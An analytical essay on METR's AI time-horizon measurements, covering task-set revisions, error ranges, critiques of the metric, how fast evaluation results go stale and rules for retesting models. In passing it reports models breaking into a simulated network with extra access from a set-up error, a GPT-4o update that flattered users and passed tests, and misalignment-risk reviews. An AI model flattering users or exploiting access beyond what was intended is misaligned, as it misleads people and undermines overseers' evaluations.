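A growth rate calculated from two published horizons can be misleading when the horizons come from different tasks and the estimates are uncertain. In early 2026, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on the January task set, though the true figure could have been as low as five or as high as 66. By November, the best models reached 27 hours on the new tasks. Comparing the two figures gives 1.2 doublings in about nine months, or one every eight months, which would mean that progress had slowed sharply, but METR measured a doubling time less than half as long.

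METR's revision in January 2026 allows a direct check, because METR estimated some models' horizons on both the original and the revised task sets:

| Task set | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-5, August 2025 | Growth | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.4 minutes | 138 minutes | 26-fold | 6.2 months |
| Revised | 3.5 minutes | 214 minutes | 61-fold | 4.9 months |

Comparing GPT-4's figure from the original set with GPT-5's from the revised one gives 40-fold growth, which differs from the growth measured within either set. No single conversion factor would fix this, because the revision lowered GPT-4's horizon by 35% but raised Claude Sonnet 3.7's by 7% and GPT-5's by 55%.

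METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, since it had no strict rule for choosing them. It changed its testing software at the same time. When it ran the original tasks on both the old and new software, two of five models did significantly better on the old software, although this explains only a small part of the change in horizons.

The best remedy is to test several of the same models on both the old and new task sets, much as bar examiners repeat some old questions in each new exam. METR did this for 14 of its 33 models; some of the others were no longer publicly available. For the earliest models, it kept the old estimates and joined them to the new ones. After the change of tasks, the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 stayed at about 196 days, but for models released since 2023 it fell by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131.

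### A firm trend from uncertain releases

Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Its horizon was 12 hours, up from 5.3, which is a gain of 1.17 doublings. Taken alone, this pair suggests that horizons double about every two months.

The error ranges are too wide to support that conclusion. A 95% range covers about 3.9 standard errors, so the standard error is about 0.54 doublings for Opus 4.5 and 0.93 for Opus 4.6. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 1.07 doublings, almost as large as the gain. The newer model's horizon could then be anywhere from half as long as the older one's to nearly ten times as long. The real uncertainty is smaller because both models attempted many of the same tasks, but only a task-by-task comparison would show how much smaller.

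A trend over many models is far more precise. If each horizon has a standard error of s doublings, the standard error of the growth rate is

s / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where tᵢ is each model's release date and t̄ the average date. The sum grows with the number of models and even faster with the length of time they cover.

Suppose horizons double every four months and each model's standard error is half a doubling. With two models released three months apart, the 95% range for the trend would run from shrinking horizons to a doubling every six weeks. With eleven models released at three-month intervals, the range for the doubling time would be 3.6 to 4.6 months. METR's actual range for models since 2023 is similar but wider, at 107 to 161 days (about 3.5 to 5.3 months).

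Errors that affect all models alike distort the trend even less. If METR's human testers were slow, every horizon might be twice as long as it should be, but the horizons would still double at the same rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to see how much uncertainty in the human times matters. METR had averaged the times of people who succeeded and treated the result as exact. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

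ErnestScribbler points out one error that could affect the trend. If METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, those tasks would appear shorter than they are, and METR would underestimate the growth in horizons. Only METR has the data to check whether this happened.

Even a firm trend may not continue. Todd says his forecasts in early 2025 were too low partly because he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure between the old rate and the new one. Epoch AI found a speed-up in three measures of capability. It did not find one in a fourth but could not rule it out, because that measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes even a real change in pace hard to detect.

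### Objections to time horizons

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions the assumption behind METR's curve that multiplying a task's human time by a given factor always adds the same difficulty for a model. Fithian refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without that assumption and found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for models as 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

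This is a good reason not to treat every doubling as equal progress. A model that got past the two-minute tasks would soon gain several doublings with little further improvement in ability. Outside that region, however, Fithian found that difficulty rose almost as METR assumes, so the objection matters more for the models of 2023 and 2024 than for those with horizons of many hours.

Other critics object to METR's tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that they are unrealistic, although people who share the graph often imply that models will soon replace much of the workforce. The tasks are mostly software problems with a clear goal and an automatic check. Such tasks are also the easiest to train for, because a developer can automatically reward a model for each correct solution. Epoch AI noted that the speed-up it found was concentrated in programming and mathematics and might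 not extend to work that is harder to check.

METR has responded by adding open-ended tasks, and the results partly support the critics. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on these hard-to-score tasks too. But a 27-hour horizon applies to tasks with checkable answers and may not apply to a typical working week.

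In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of its Capabilities Index. Even a correct ranking on the index may not show whether the best model is good enough for a particular job.

The sharpest criticism, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), compares horizons projected from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. For the leading models on 1 September 2026, the projected 80% horizon is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies that models were 80% reliable only on real tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

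Much of this gap comes from the projection. Naam converted scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index into a time horizon instead of using one that METR had measured. Ho and colleagues had shown that such a conversion works fairly well for models up to GPT-5. Their formula gives about four minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5, close to METR's estimates. But applying it to much stronger models extrapolates well beyond the data. In October 2026, Todd judged that an 80% horizon of six hours by the end of the year seemed on track. If six hours is roughly right, the gap between METR's tasks and OpenAI's own work is about 30-fold, not 133-fold.

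A 30-fold gap is still large, but part of it may arise because some tasks inside companies are impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Suppose a model has a four-hour horizon on feasible tasks and its success rate falls with task length as in the earlier example, so its 80% horizon is one hour. If 10% of requests are impossible, for instance because essential information is missing, the 80% horizon drops to half an hour. If 20% are impossible, the model cannot reach 80% on tasks of any length. The internal figures are therefore a fair measure of how often people get what they ask for, but they may understate what the models can do.

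Naam is right that benchmark horizons poorly predict how long a model can work unsupervised in a company, but they can still be useful for comparing models. If real work shortens every model's horizon by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same. Naam argues that the doubling time does change, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than projected. Four months is a short period for a trend, but more data of this kind would be the best test of whether progress on benchmarks carries over to work.

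### How long a result stays current

A score for a fixed snapshot remains a measure of that snapshot, though analysts may revise it. AXRP published its figure of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Opus 4.5 on 3 January 2026, and METR's new task set raised it to 5 hours and 20 minutes before the end of the month. The score can still become outdated as a measure of what the best models can do. In mid-January, Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon METR had measured. By early March, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was more than twice as long.

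Findings that a model can do something stay true longer than findings that no model can. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. A model first beat the institute's small, weakly defended network in April 2026. On 1 December the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten its hardest one. Nobody was defending that network, and a set-up error gave the models extra access. Even so, anyone who relied in the spring on models failing against the hardest network would have had to reconsider within eight months.

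Broader judgements of risk can also become outdated. In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. A judgement based on limited capabilities has to be made again when a more capable model arrives, whereas one based on good safeguards can remain valid if the safeguards still work.

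Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how soon. If a danger would require a horizon m times longer than today's, and horizons double every d months, the time left is

d × log₂(m)

If a model's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a fourfold margin lasts 7.2 months. But the margin lasts only 2.9 months if the true horizon is 2.3 times the estimate, the upper end of METR's range for Opus 4.5. Evaluators should therefore calculate the time left from the upper end of the range. No one has shown that a particular danger begins at a particular horizon, so evaluators can use the resulting date to plan the next test but not to predict harm.

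### Rules for testing again

Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter promise to update their risk report on a model when its capabilities change materially, for example through further post-training, new tools or more computing power for each answer. For their most capable models, they must also provide an update at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant has changed.

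Companies' early safety frameworks used similar intervals. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to retest its models after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, and Anthropic's policy called for a new assessment after six. Both companies have since revised their rules. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, leading models' time horizons grow by 78% in three months and more than triple in six, so an interval that seemed cautious in 2024 now allows much more change between tests.

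Rules based on events keep up with faster progress, but somebody has to notice the event. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o passed the company's standard tests because none of them measured flattery. A model may also need retesting even if its weights haven't changed. Changing the harness almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. If a better harness appears after a safety test, the result may understate what the model can now do.
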